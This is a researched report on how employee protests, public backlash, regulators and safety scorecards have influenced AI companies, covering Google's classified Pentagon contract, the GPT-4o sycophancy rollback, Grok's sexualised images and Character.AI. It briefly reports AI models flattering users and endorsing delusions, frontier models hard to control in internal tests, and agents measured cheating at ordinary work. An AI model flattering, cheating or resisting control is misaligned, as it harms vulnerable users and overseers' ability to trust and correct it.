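In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts allowing any lawful use of their models. After the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February, Turner and a few friends petitioned Dean to oppose a similar deal at Google, gathering about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google's research division within a day or two. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in March. Turner also wrote 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight rules. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposals, but they never gave him an assessment.

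On April 27 a wider group sent Pichai a letter. It had more than 600 signatures, including those of over 20 directors and vice-presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the signatories wanted Google to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google could not monitor its models on networks cut off from the internet, so its staff would have to rely on the Pentagon's account of how it used them.

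Google extended its Pentagon contract to classified networks that same day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The Pentagon may now use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". The contract states the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But this wording does not bind the Pentagon, according to legal experts interviewed for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Google also has no veto over particular uses and must adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

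| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | More than 4,000 | More than 600, rising to about 1,000 |
| Share of Alphabet's staff | About 5% | About 0.5% |
| Main demand | Cancel Maven and never build warfare technology | Refuse all classified military work |
| Management's response | Let the contract expire and published a weapons pledge | Signed, and told staff it "proudly" worked with the military |
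| Result | Google left Maven, but dropped the pledge in 2025 | The contract went ahead and some staff resigned |

The percentages are based on an assumed workforce of about 85,000 in early 2018 and 190,000 by late 2025. They somewhat overstate the contrast, because the 2018 petition circulated for months and the organisers of the 2026 letter had much less time.

### Why the second protest failed

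Many employees did not know about the deal, which Google never announced internally. Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company had responded to the protest against that project by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She also thought that layoffs had weakened tech workers, and that managers hoped AI might replace some engineers.

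Refusing military work had also become riskier for Google. In 2018 the company risked losing bids, but by April 2026 its managers had seen the government label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. They could point out that OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms. A Google researcher told Fortune that management might be hoping people had moved on after the anger at OpenAI, which users had boycotted two months earlier. Google's deal attracted less attention, although legal experts considered its terms weaker than OpenAI's.

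These changes happened together, so comparing the two protests cannot show which mattered most. The lower turnout was probably due partly to Google's secrecy, not only to staff caring less.

Ethical objections still had some influence inside Google. In February it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its proposal had been among the successful ones. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but the decision followed an ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic had entered the same contest during its own dispute with the Pentagon, even though it refused contract terms that Google accepted.

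The Maven protest still affected Google's reputation with the Pentagon, an important customer. In March 2026 The New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract in 2018. The brief that Dean and others signed added to their concern that Google might back out again. This hesitation may have delayed the deal. It may also have encouraged Google's managers to accept loose terms to prove they were reliable.

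### Resignations and a union

More people left after Google signed. Turner resigned in June, as did a Google director who said that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, 2026). In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori quit over Google's work for the American and Israeli militaries, she told Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon deployed its AI, according to the Chinese news site Guancha.

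Dean left in August, more than three months after the signing, so his departure does not test Turner's earlier belief that Dean could stop the deal by threatening to leave. Turner guesses that Dean never made the threat, and says that no public information connects the departure to the Pentagon. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports the departure alongside other troubles at DeepMind.

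Some of the remaining staff want a union. On November 12 two British unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot covering about 1,000 DeepMind employees. Google would have to respect the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The organisers want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's lawyers argue the staff may negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. If they are right, the staff could win the ballot and still have no say over military contracts.

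Formal rules and publicity are both helping the organisers. Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google agreed to let another union recruit in its UK offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces. After Liguori made DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism public, the company began looking at ways to amend it, including for people who had already signed.

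### Protests over Israeli contracts

Staff protests over work for the Israeli government have had different results. In April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and California against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google shares with Amazon. Google kept the contract and dismissed 28 people within days, and about 50 in all by the organisers' count. The protesters were few, and occupying offices gave Google grounds to dismiss them that a petition would not have. Google also stood to lose far more revenue by dropping Nimbus than it had by dropping Maven.

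Microsoft made a partial concession in 2025. In August The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Current and former employees, who had been protesting against Microsoft's Israeli contracts for more than a year, set up a camp at its headquarters that month and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismissed several of the employees. In September Smith announced that the company had cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry because its own review had supported parts of the newspaper's report. Its other business with the Israeli military continued.

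The new evidence probably mattered more than the sit-in. A Microsoft review completed in May had found no sign of misuse, and protests at that time had not changed the company's position. Once reporters described a specific use that broke Microsoft's terms of service, managers could end that use without dropping the customer entirely. Staff kept the issue in the news and gave managers another reason to act. According to The Guardian's sources, Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, so Microsoft's decision may have changed little beyond which company stored the recordings.

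The reporting that led Microsoft to act would be much harder to do on a classified network. The journalists had sources who knew what Unit 8200 was storing, and Microsoft could check part of the reporting against its own business records.

### When OpenAI's staff prevailed

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which made up most of some people's savings. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, and within days OpenAI dropped the terms and began releasing former staff from them.

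OpenAI could give way easily because it lost no customers or products by doing so, and because the threat alarmed current employees, who would all leave one day. DeepMind moved to amend its own clause for similar reasons. Such concessions are worth more than what the company gives up, however, because former staff are one of the few ways outsiders learn about unsafe conduct.

The largest staff revolt in the industry sought Sam Altman's return as OpenAI's chief executive, not restraint. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

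This threat was unusually credible because Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone who left. Employees also had a financial interest in Altman's return, since the crisis endangered an upcoming sale of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Loyalty and anger at how the board handled the dismissal also motivated them. The board existed partly to restrain the company if safety required it, and the staff overruled it without knowing its full reasons. Employees with this much power can make a company more cautious only if most of them want it to be.

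### How other AI companies came back

OpenAI relaxed its limits on military work before Google did. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words but kept a ban on developing weapons. That December it began working with Anduril, an American arms maker, on defences against drones. In June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and in February 2026 it agreed to put its models on classified networks.

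Meta's licence for its downloadable Llama models also prohibited military use. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors, a few days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an early Llama model. Meta could not take back the copies in China, so the ban mainly restricted users who chose to follow it. In May 2025 Meta announced that it would work with Anduril to develop headsets for soldiers.

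Anthropic allowed selected agencies to use Claude for intelligence analysis in 2024, and that November it started supplying American defence agencies through the software company Palantir. It did military work like its competitors, but differed from them in keeping its two restrictions. By May 1, 2026, Google was one of eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

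### Rivalry, war, money and pressure

Meta justified its change by the need to compete with China, and Google cited global competition without naming a country. Companies have an obvious reason to prefer this explanation to a commercial one. The rivalry was already well known when Google made its pledge, since the Chinese government had announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. It became more pressing as Chinese models improved. DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones two weeks before Google changed its principles, but a year after OpenAI changed its policy.

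The war in Ukraine made defence work more respectable in the United States and among German banks, and showed how much modern armies rely on drones and software. War can also turn staff against defence work. The protests at Google and Microsoft in 2024 and 2025 were about Gaza, and several people who left DeepMind in 2026 objected to AI's role in actual military operations.

Money explains less of the AI companies' return to military work than it did in Japan or Germany, where arms makers received orders several times larger than before. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were worth up to $200 million each, a small sum for any of them. Cloud contracts are much larger, so Google, Microsoft and Amazon had more to gain. Companies may also have expected the first contracts to lead to bigger ones, as Google's executives did with Maven.

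OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google had all loosened their rules before the Pentagon set its deadline in January 2026, so government pressure cannot explain those first changes. It does help explain why so many companies then accepted "any lawful use". Turner had warned colleagues that Google was likely to give in, partly because it held many government contracts and the government had brought antitrust cases against it.

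The order of events suggests that the stigma weakened in steps. Each company that accepted military work made it less remarkable for the next one to do so, and left engineers who objected with fewer places to go. Someone who quit Google over Maven in 2018 could join another AI laboratory that did no military work, but by 2026 nearly all the leading American laboratories did some. When Turner wrote about leaving, he described himself as unemployed.

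### Staff who think their own models unsafe

Employees have also begun to object to releasing the models themselves. In November 2026 Mills reported for Axios that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff can judge this danger better than the dangers of a distant military use, because they run the tests.

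Some told Axios that the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither company committed in its reply to withholding a particular model. No evidence links OpenAI's halted roll-out in September to pressure from staff.

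The 2023 employee revolt at OpenAI worked because nearly everyone there made the same demand and had another job waiting. So far, employees who want to stop a release have neither advantage. They would also be asking colleagues to accept a delay that could reduce the value of their shares, just as Anthropic prepares to go public.

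## AI products withdrawn, changed or kept after public anger

In November 2022 Meta launched a public demo of Galactica, an AI model meant to help scientists find and write research. Users showed that it would produce convincing false science with invented references, and Meta took the demo down after two days. Companies have sometimes changed an AI product within a day because of anger among users and in the press, whereas Google's employees campaigned for months before the company gave up Project Maven.

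### Seven episodes compared

In the table, official pressure means action by regulators, courts or attorneys general, who are the chief legal officers of US states.

| Episode | People harmed or offended | Days until the company acted | What changed | Official pressure by then | Did the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Galactica, November 2022 | Scientists and readers of false text | 2 after release | Meta removed the public demo | None known | Yes, though researchers could still obtain the model |
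| Google's Gemini images of people, February 2024 | Users offended by historically false pictures | 21 after release, but only about 2 after criticism spread | Google paused images of people | None known | Until August 2024, when a revised version returned |
| Microsoft's Recall, May 2024 | Windows users at risk of data theft | 18 after the announcement | Microsoft made it optional and encrypted its data, then postponed it | Questions from the UK privacy regulator | Yes, the safeguards remained at release in April 2025 |
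| Flattering update to GPT-4o, April 2025 | ChatGPT users, some of them vulnerable | 3 after the roll-out began | OpenAI restored the previous version | None known | Partly, since the older version also flattered |
| Removal of GPT-4o, August 2025 | Users attached to the model | 1 | OpenAI brought it back for paying users | None known over the removal | Until February 2026 |
| Grok's sexualised images, January 2026 | Women and children in the images | A few weeks to a first limit, then about 6 days to a second | xAI charged for the tool on X, then blocked some edits | A UK deadline, then an investigation and two national blocks | The worldwide limits left out the separate Grok app |
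| Character.AI's chats with minors, to 2025 | Young users and their families | 372 after the first lawsuit over a death | The company ended open-ended chat for under-18s | Lawsuits, attorneys general and a federal inquiry | No known reversal before its bankruptcy in October 2026 |

The fastest reversals cost the companies little money. Galactica's demo was free, OpenAI still had the earlier version of GPT-4o, and bringing GPT-4o back in August 2025 pleased paying customers. Character.AI took longest, and it had to turn away some of its users.

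In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, from chatbots to policing software. Organisations had dropped 24 of the systems, at least in some places. They dropped consumer products faster than systems used on people who might not know about them, and a stand-alone chatbot was easier to drop than an algorithm built into a bureaucracy. The researchers chose well-documented cases from many fields, so their results don't show how often such campaigns succeed in general.

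Public anger at AI products is not always about danger. Gemini angered people by drawing Nazi-era German soldiers and America's founding fathers as people of several races. Google had been trying to avoid a different criticism when it tuned the tool to show a range of people, and it explained that it had not allowed for requests where this made no sense.

Recall is a better example of publicity making a product safer. The feature took regular snapshots of a user's screen for the user to search later, and security researchers showed that malware could easily copy the stored data. Their criticism came before the general release and identified a flaw that Microsoft could fix. But Microsoft was also under pressure from Congress. It postponed Recall on the day its president, Brad Smith, testified there about the company's earlier security failures.

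### GPT-4o, the model users wanted back

In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o that was meant to please users and was trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

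A small group of users tried the update and liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery. It went with the users' verdict and began the roll-out on April 24. The model praised people and also endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it was supporting delusions.

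OpenAI changed GPT‑4o's system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the old version of the model the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company promised to block future launches over behaviour problems, even when trial results looked good.

Users caused the mistake and also exposed it. Someone rating a single flattering answer may enjoy it, but the fault became obvious when people compared answers online and began baiting the chatbot into absurd compliments. Klein and Leffler assume in their model that customers recognise a bad product once they have used it, but people can enjoy the flattery that makes a chatbot bad for them.

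The restored version was still prone to flattery, and by summer the press was reporting on users who had developed delusions. On August 7 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained during a public question session with Sam Altman, and some were cancelling their subscriptions, according to Ticong (2025) in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. The company reversed course within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that days later OpenAI made the model available by default to all paying users, and that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Altman said that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its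 GPT-5 launch*).

OpenAI did not give safety as its reason for removing GPT-4o in August, so the model's return is weak evidence that users overruled a safety decision. The evidence from October is stronger. In a public question session that month, Altman said GPT-4o "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want" and promised that paying adults could keep it for the time being. By then OpenAI knew of the harm, and it kept selling access while its most loyal customers demanded that it do so.

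On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models now offered the warmth people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The notice gave no safety reason. But people briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that officials had said in internal meetings that they were dropping the model partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain (*Inside OpenAI’s Decision to Kill the AI Model*, in To Vima).

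By early February OpenAI faced 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. A California judge had just combined the cases. The plaintiffs' lawyers say the lawsuits forced the company to act, though they have an obvious interest in saying so. The first lawsuit over a death was filed in late August 2025, after OpenAI had brought the model back, so legal pressure grew between the two decisions.

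The cost of removing GPT-4o fell over the same months because fewer people were using it. The remaining 0.1% could still have been hundreds of thousands of people, all paying at least $20 a month. If 300,000 of them had cancelled for good, OpenAI would have lost at least $72 million a year, a small part of its revenue, and most of them would probably have stayed. Falling use alone might therefore explain the retirement, and the public evidence is not enough to tell whether the lawsuits contributed.

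More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement of GPT-4o. One user told the Journal that the model had talked him out of suicide, and others feared that removing it could lead to deaths. Weighing these accounts against the lawsuits would have been hard even for a company that cared only about users' welfare. The retirement was also incomplete, since developers can still build on the model through OpenAI's API, its service for outside software, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some devoted users had been making their own replacements.

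### What users complain about

The campaign to keep GPT-4o was unusually emotional, but most other complaints about chatbots also concern what the user gets. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 posts written between October 2022 and December 2025 on Reddit forums about AI products. They used a language model to label the attitude and subjects of posts that mentioned an AI model or company. They then compared posts from before and after each release, using 46 days on either side for OpenAI releases.

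After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points, the largest such rise for any OpenAI model since the original ChatGPT. Complaints about declining performance rose by 9.3 points, disappointment after the hype by 8.8 and frustration over removed features by 6.8. Posts about trust and safety fell by 3.3 points. Some of that fall may be due to dilution, since the number of posts examined rose by a fifth and most of the new anger was about other issues.

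The researchers list the five subjects that grew most after each of five releases: GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude 4 and DeepSeek R1. Only one of the 25, "ethical and bias concerns", is mainly ethical. It rose by 3.8 points after GPT-5.1, and its definition also includes complaints about usage limits. Frustration with the model's refusals and content rules rose by almost as much after the same release. Some users protested that new safety measures were blocking conversations they had been having for months.

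The complaints that grew were rarely about danger to other people, and Awan and colleagues' survey is consistent with this. Rahimzadeh and colleagues have no separate category for danger to others, so they can't give its exact share. Reddit users are also more technical than the public, and someone harmed by a chatbot's user has little reason to post in a forum about the chatbot. The people with the most serious complaints may never appear in the feedback a company collects from its customers.

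### Grok, day by day

The Grok case shows how a company responded when most of the anger came from people other than its satisfied users. Around the start of 2026, people on the social network X began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Nolan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* that researchers had found Grok producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Grok's developer, xAI, had merged with X in 2025, so one company controlled both the tool and the platform where the images appeared.

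| January 2026 | Pressure | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| First days | Public outcry | Warned users against making illegal content |
| 5th | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X and set a deadline of the 9th | None announced that day |
| 9th | Ofcom's deadline | Limited Grok's image tool on X to paying subscribers |
| 10th–11th | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok | None announced |
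| 12th | Ofcom opened a formal investigation | None announced |
| By the 15th | Investigation and threat of a UK block | Stopped edits on X that put real people in revealing clothing, and announced wider blocks where such images were illegal |

While the company faced mainly public outcry, it did not change the tool, and its warning put the responsibility on users. *UK Regulators Move to Curb AI Nudification Tools*, by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, gives Ofcom's deadline, and the company introduced its first restriction that day. This looks like a response to the regulator, though a company can also need a few days to react to the press.

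The first restriction was weak. The separate Grok app still made images for people who did not pay, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Victims called the change insulting. The British prime minister's office said the change merely turned creating unlawful images into "a premium service", but also that X had shown it could move quickly when it wanted to. The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes* reports that Ofcom could next have recommended suspending access to X in Britain.

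The second set of restrictions came within days of that threat, and where they applied helps separate the effects of publicity from those of law. The block on editing pictures of real people applied worldwide to the public Grok account on X, according to The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use*. It did not cover the separate app. Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash* explains that the company would block such edits across all its Grok products only in countries where they were illegal.

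The company restricted the tool worldwide where its results appeared in public, but restricted private use only where the law required it. It may have imposed the worldwide restriction to protect its reputation, since journalists and victims could see pictures posted on X, or to satisfy several regulators at once. The law seems to explain the limits on the app better than reputation does, because the company faced reputational pressure in every country but varied the limits according to the law.

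Ofcom (2026) welcomed the new measures but kept investigating what had gone wrong. The EU later formally banned AI "nudification" apps, and the ban began to apply in December 2026.

xAI had less to fear from its customers than most AI companies. The Grok users whom Awan and colleagues surveyed gave its content policy as their main reason for choosing it, so some would have objected to tighter limits. The people in the pictures did not have to be customers at all. Many did use X, but they could not protect themselves by leaving, because someone else could still upload their photographs.

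### Character.AI and its young users

In Character.AI's case the victims were the company's own users, yet it took a year to make its most important change. The start-up, founded by two former Google researchers, let people talk to AI characters and was popular with teenagers. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intense conversations with one of its characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google on October 22, 2024.

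Character.AI announced new protections the same day, including messages directing users to a suicide hotline. Two Texas families sued in December, alleging that the chatbots had exposed their children to sexual content and encouraged self-harm. Days later the company described a separate, more restricted model for teenagers and promised controls for parents. The Texas attorney general opened an investigation the same week.

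These measures left the main product in place, so teenagers could still talk to the characters for hours. Their attachment to the characters was much of what families were complaining about, but it also made the app successful. A warning message is easy to add, while ending the conversations would mean losing users.

The legal risk grew during 2025. In May a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as speech protected by the First Amendment. In August, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would answer for knowingly harming children. In September more families sued, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, to explain how they protected minors. In October California adopted a law on companion chatbots, and on October 28 two US senators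 introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

The next day Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25 and limit them to two hours a day until then. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. It said that minors made up less than 10% of its users, which suggests that it would lose only limited business, although some minors may have been among its heaviest users.

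Publicity and legal liability are hard to separate here because much of the publicity came from the lawsuits. Garcia's complaint made her son's conversations public, and later complaints gave reporters new cases. Still, the two kinds of pressure seem to have produced different responses. Character.AI responded to the first publicity within a day, but with changes that let teenagers stay on the service. It ended open-ended conversations for teenagers only after courts, regulators and legislators had all become involved.

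In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several of the families. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI that month, so ending the chats did not end the company's liability for what had already happened. Character.AI announced bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It had lost young users, incurred legal costs and faced much larger competitors, so the bankruptcy does not show that reputational cost destroyed the company.

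Other companies could conclude from this that they should keep minors away from companion chatbots from the start. They could instead conclude that attracting teenagers pays for several years before the company faces consequences, which might appeal to founders who expect to sell or leave the business before then.

### What publicity achieves without the law

Galactica, the Gemini pictures and the GPT-4o update show that publicity can change a product when no official is known to have intervened. In each case, though, the company could easily reverse course, and the faults embarrassed it in front of the users it wanted. Grok and Character.AI, the two cases with the most serious harm, also had the most official pressure. Serious harm attracts both reporters and regulators, so the effects of publicity and official pressure would be hard to separate even with more cases.

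In Johnson and colleagues' 40 cases, most of the organisations that dropped an algorithm did so voluntarily. Courts and enforcement agencies took far longer, often years. Lawyers spent about 2,000 hours challenging Idaho's use of an algorithm to cut disabled people's home care. But a voluntary withdrawal can still follow official attention. Oregon's child welfare agency dropped an algorithm for screening abuse reports two weeks after the Associated Press wrote about it, and a US senator had contacted the agency right after the story.

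Publicity also tends to end one use of a product while the product stays on sale. When Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, software that predicted where crimes would happen, its maker renamed itself and kept selling to other cities. Palo Alto, California, also cancelled its contract, but the company still had dozens of others.

### How rare withdrawals are

Public anger leads organisations to withdraw AI products less often than famous reversals suggest. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 (4.3%) in which an organisation abandoned the system. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found that companies and other organisations discontinued a product or feature after 47 of 1,060 incidents (4.4%) and changed a design after 112 (10.6%). The two collections may overlap, so the second count only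 partly confirms the first.

These figures do not mean that companies ignored the other complaints. Some incidents were minor, and in others a repair made more sense than withdrawal. Chappidi and Singh did not count a system as abandoned if the organisation only updated it or later brought it back, so their definition would exclude Gemini's pictures of people and Recall.

Criticism from users, experts, reporters or others contributed to about half of the 91 abandonments, and legal concerns to about two-fifths. The categories overlap, and both counts depend on what outsiders could learn. An organisation's stated reason may not fully explain why it withdrew a system. For example, when Stanford University researchers withdrew Alpaca, a language model that critics had faulted for spreading misinformation, the university's spokesperson mentioned the cost of running it.

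Incident databases also miss most of what happens before release, since 85% of the abandoned systems were already in use. Chappidi and Singh therefore asked people who build AI systems about projects that their organisations had abandoned, or should have, and collected 17 examples. Technical problems mattered in 14, feedback from users, staff or others in eight, ethical concerns in three and legal concerns in one. The sample is tiny and the respondents volunteered, but it suggests that technical problems end more AI projects than ethical or legal concerns do.

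If fear of bad publicity kept anyone from proposing a project, neither the database nor the survey would include it, so both may understate the constraint. Public withdrawals may overstate it, because reporters can most easily cover products that anyone can try, and a demo or feature could be far easier to withdraw than a model that the company relies on for its own work.

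## Safety scorecards, voluntary promises and incidents the public did not see

Users noticed the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because anyone with an account could try it. But outsiders cannot check how well a company protects a model from theft or what its tests found before release. Since 2023, several groups have graded AI companies on such matters, using what the companies publish or agree to tell them. Some of these groups hope that poor grades will shame companies into improving.

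### An audit of promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have testers attack a model before its release, to report what it can and cannot do, and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

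*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on these promises, using evidence from each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored 13%.

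Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 published no evidence of any of the three measures the researchers looked for. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could point to an arrangement for sharing non-public information about risks with the government. The highest average score, 92%, was for labelling AI-made pictures and sound, but half the companies had no models that make either and could pass without doing anything.

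A company could score zero and still have kept its promises, because only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and a detailed account of security measures might help a thief. Wang and colleagues also have no scores from before the promises, so they cannot tell whether signing changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. The researchers think the first group scored higher because its business practices already fitted the commitments better. The White House had set up no way to monitor the promises, and a company that ignored them had little reason to expect exposure.

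### Transparency scores that rose and then fell

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) began a series that allows some comparison over time. Each edition scores AI developers on how many of 100 pieces of information they disclose, such as where their training data came from and who uses their models.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score out of 100 | Source of the information |
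|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports that the companies submitted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Seven company reports, and public documents for the other six |

The rise in 2024 is the best evidence that grading can change what companies do. The researchers kept the same 100 indicators, and companies disclosed new information on an average of about 17 of them. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) suggests that the index, together with other interventions, drives such improvements. But the researchers had also started asking companies to submit reports, and answering a questionnaire is much easier for a company than delaying a product.

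Part of the later fall comes from a harder test. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only nine indicators unchanged, tightened some of the others and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. Companies also became less willing to take part. The team approached 23 developers, up from 19, but the number that sent reports fell from 14 to seven. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. Among companies scored in both years, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Mistral sent a report in 2024 but not in 2025.

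Some of the lowest scorers improved. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, and Amazon rose from 12 to at least 26 despite the stricter indicators. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI went from the two most transparent in 2023 to the two least transparent in 2025. Very low scores tend to rise and very high ones tend to fall even if nobody reacts to them, so these changes are weak evidence that shame makes the lowest scorers improve.

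The three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which can ask a supplier more questions than a consumer can. The biggest American developers clustered in the middle. Wan and colleagues infer that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little benefit in a high one. If so, a scorecard can keep a company from falling far behind its rivals but does little to stop all of them from becoming more secretive together.

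### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) openly aims to create "reputational pressure". The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for much stricter control of advanced AI. In the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators covering areas such as risk testing, present harms and plans for keeping control of very capable systems.

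| Company | Grade in December 2025 | Grade in July 2026 | Answered the institute's 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | No |

Meta is the clearest case of a low scorer that improved. It was the only company to fail in the first edition in 2024, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. It has since published a more detailed safety framework, which sets out the dangers a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. However, the Future of Life Institute notes that Meta and four rivals published or updated such frameworks as American and European legal deadlines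 approached. Those deadlines could explain Meta's progress even if the grades had no effect.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and noted that hardly any had wanted to take part at first. He has an obvious interest in believing that the survey has influence. Mistral objected that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which reports both comments, adds that several of the graders are well known for warning about advanced AI. A company can therefore dismiss a bad grade as the opinion of its critics.

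Customers may not find the grades very useful either. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that they do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched on December 1, 2026, comes closer to what buyers need to know because its researchers test the models themselves. One of its 17 tests measures how often AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) cheat at ordinary work.

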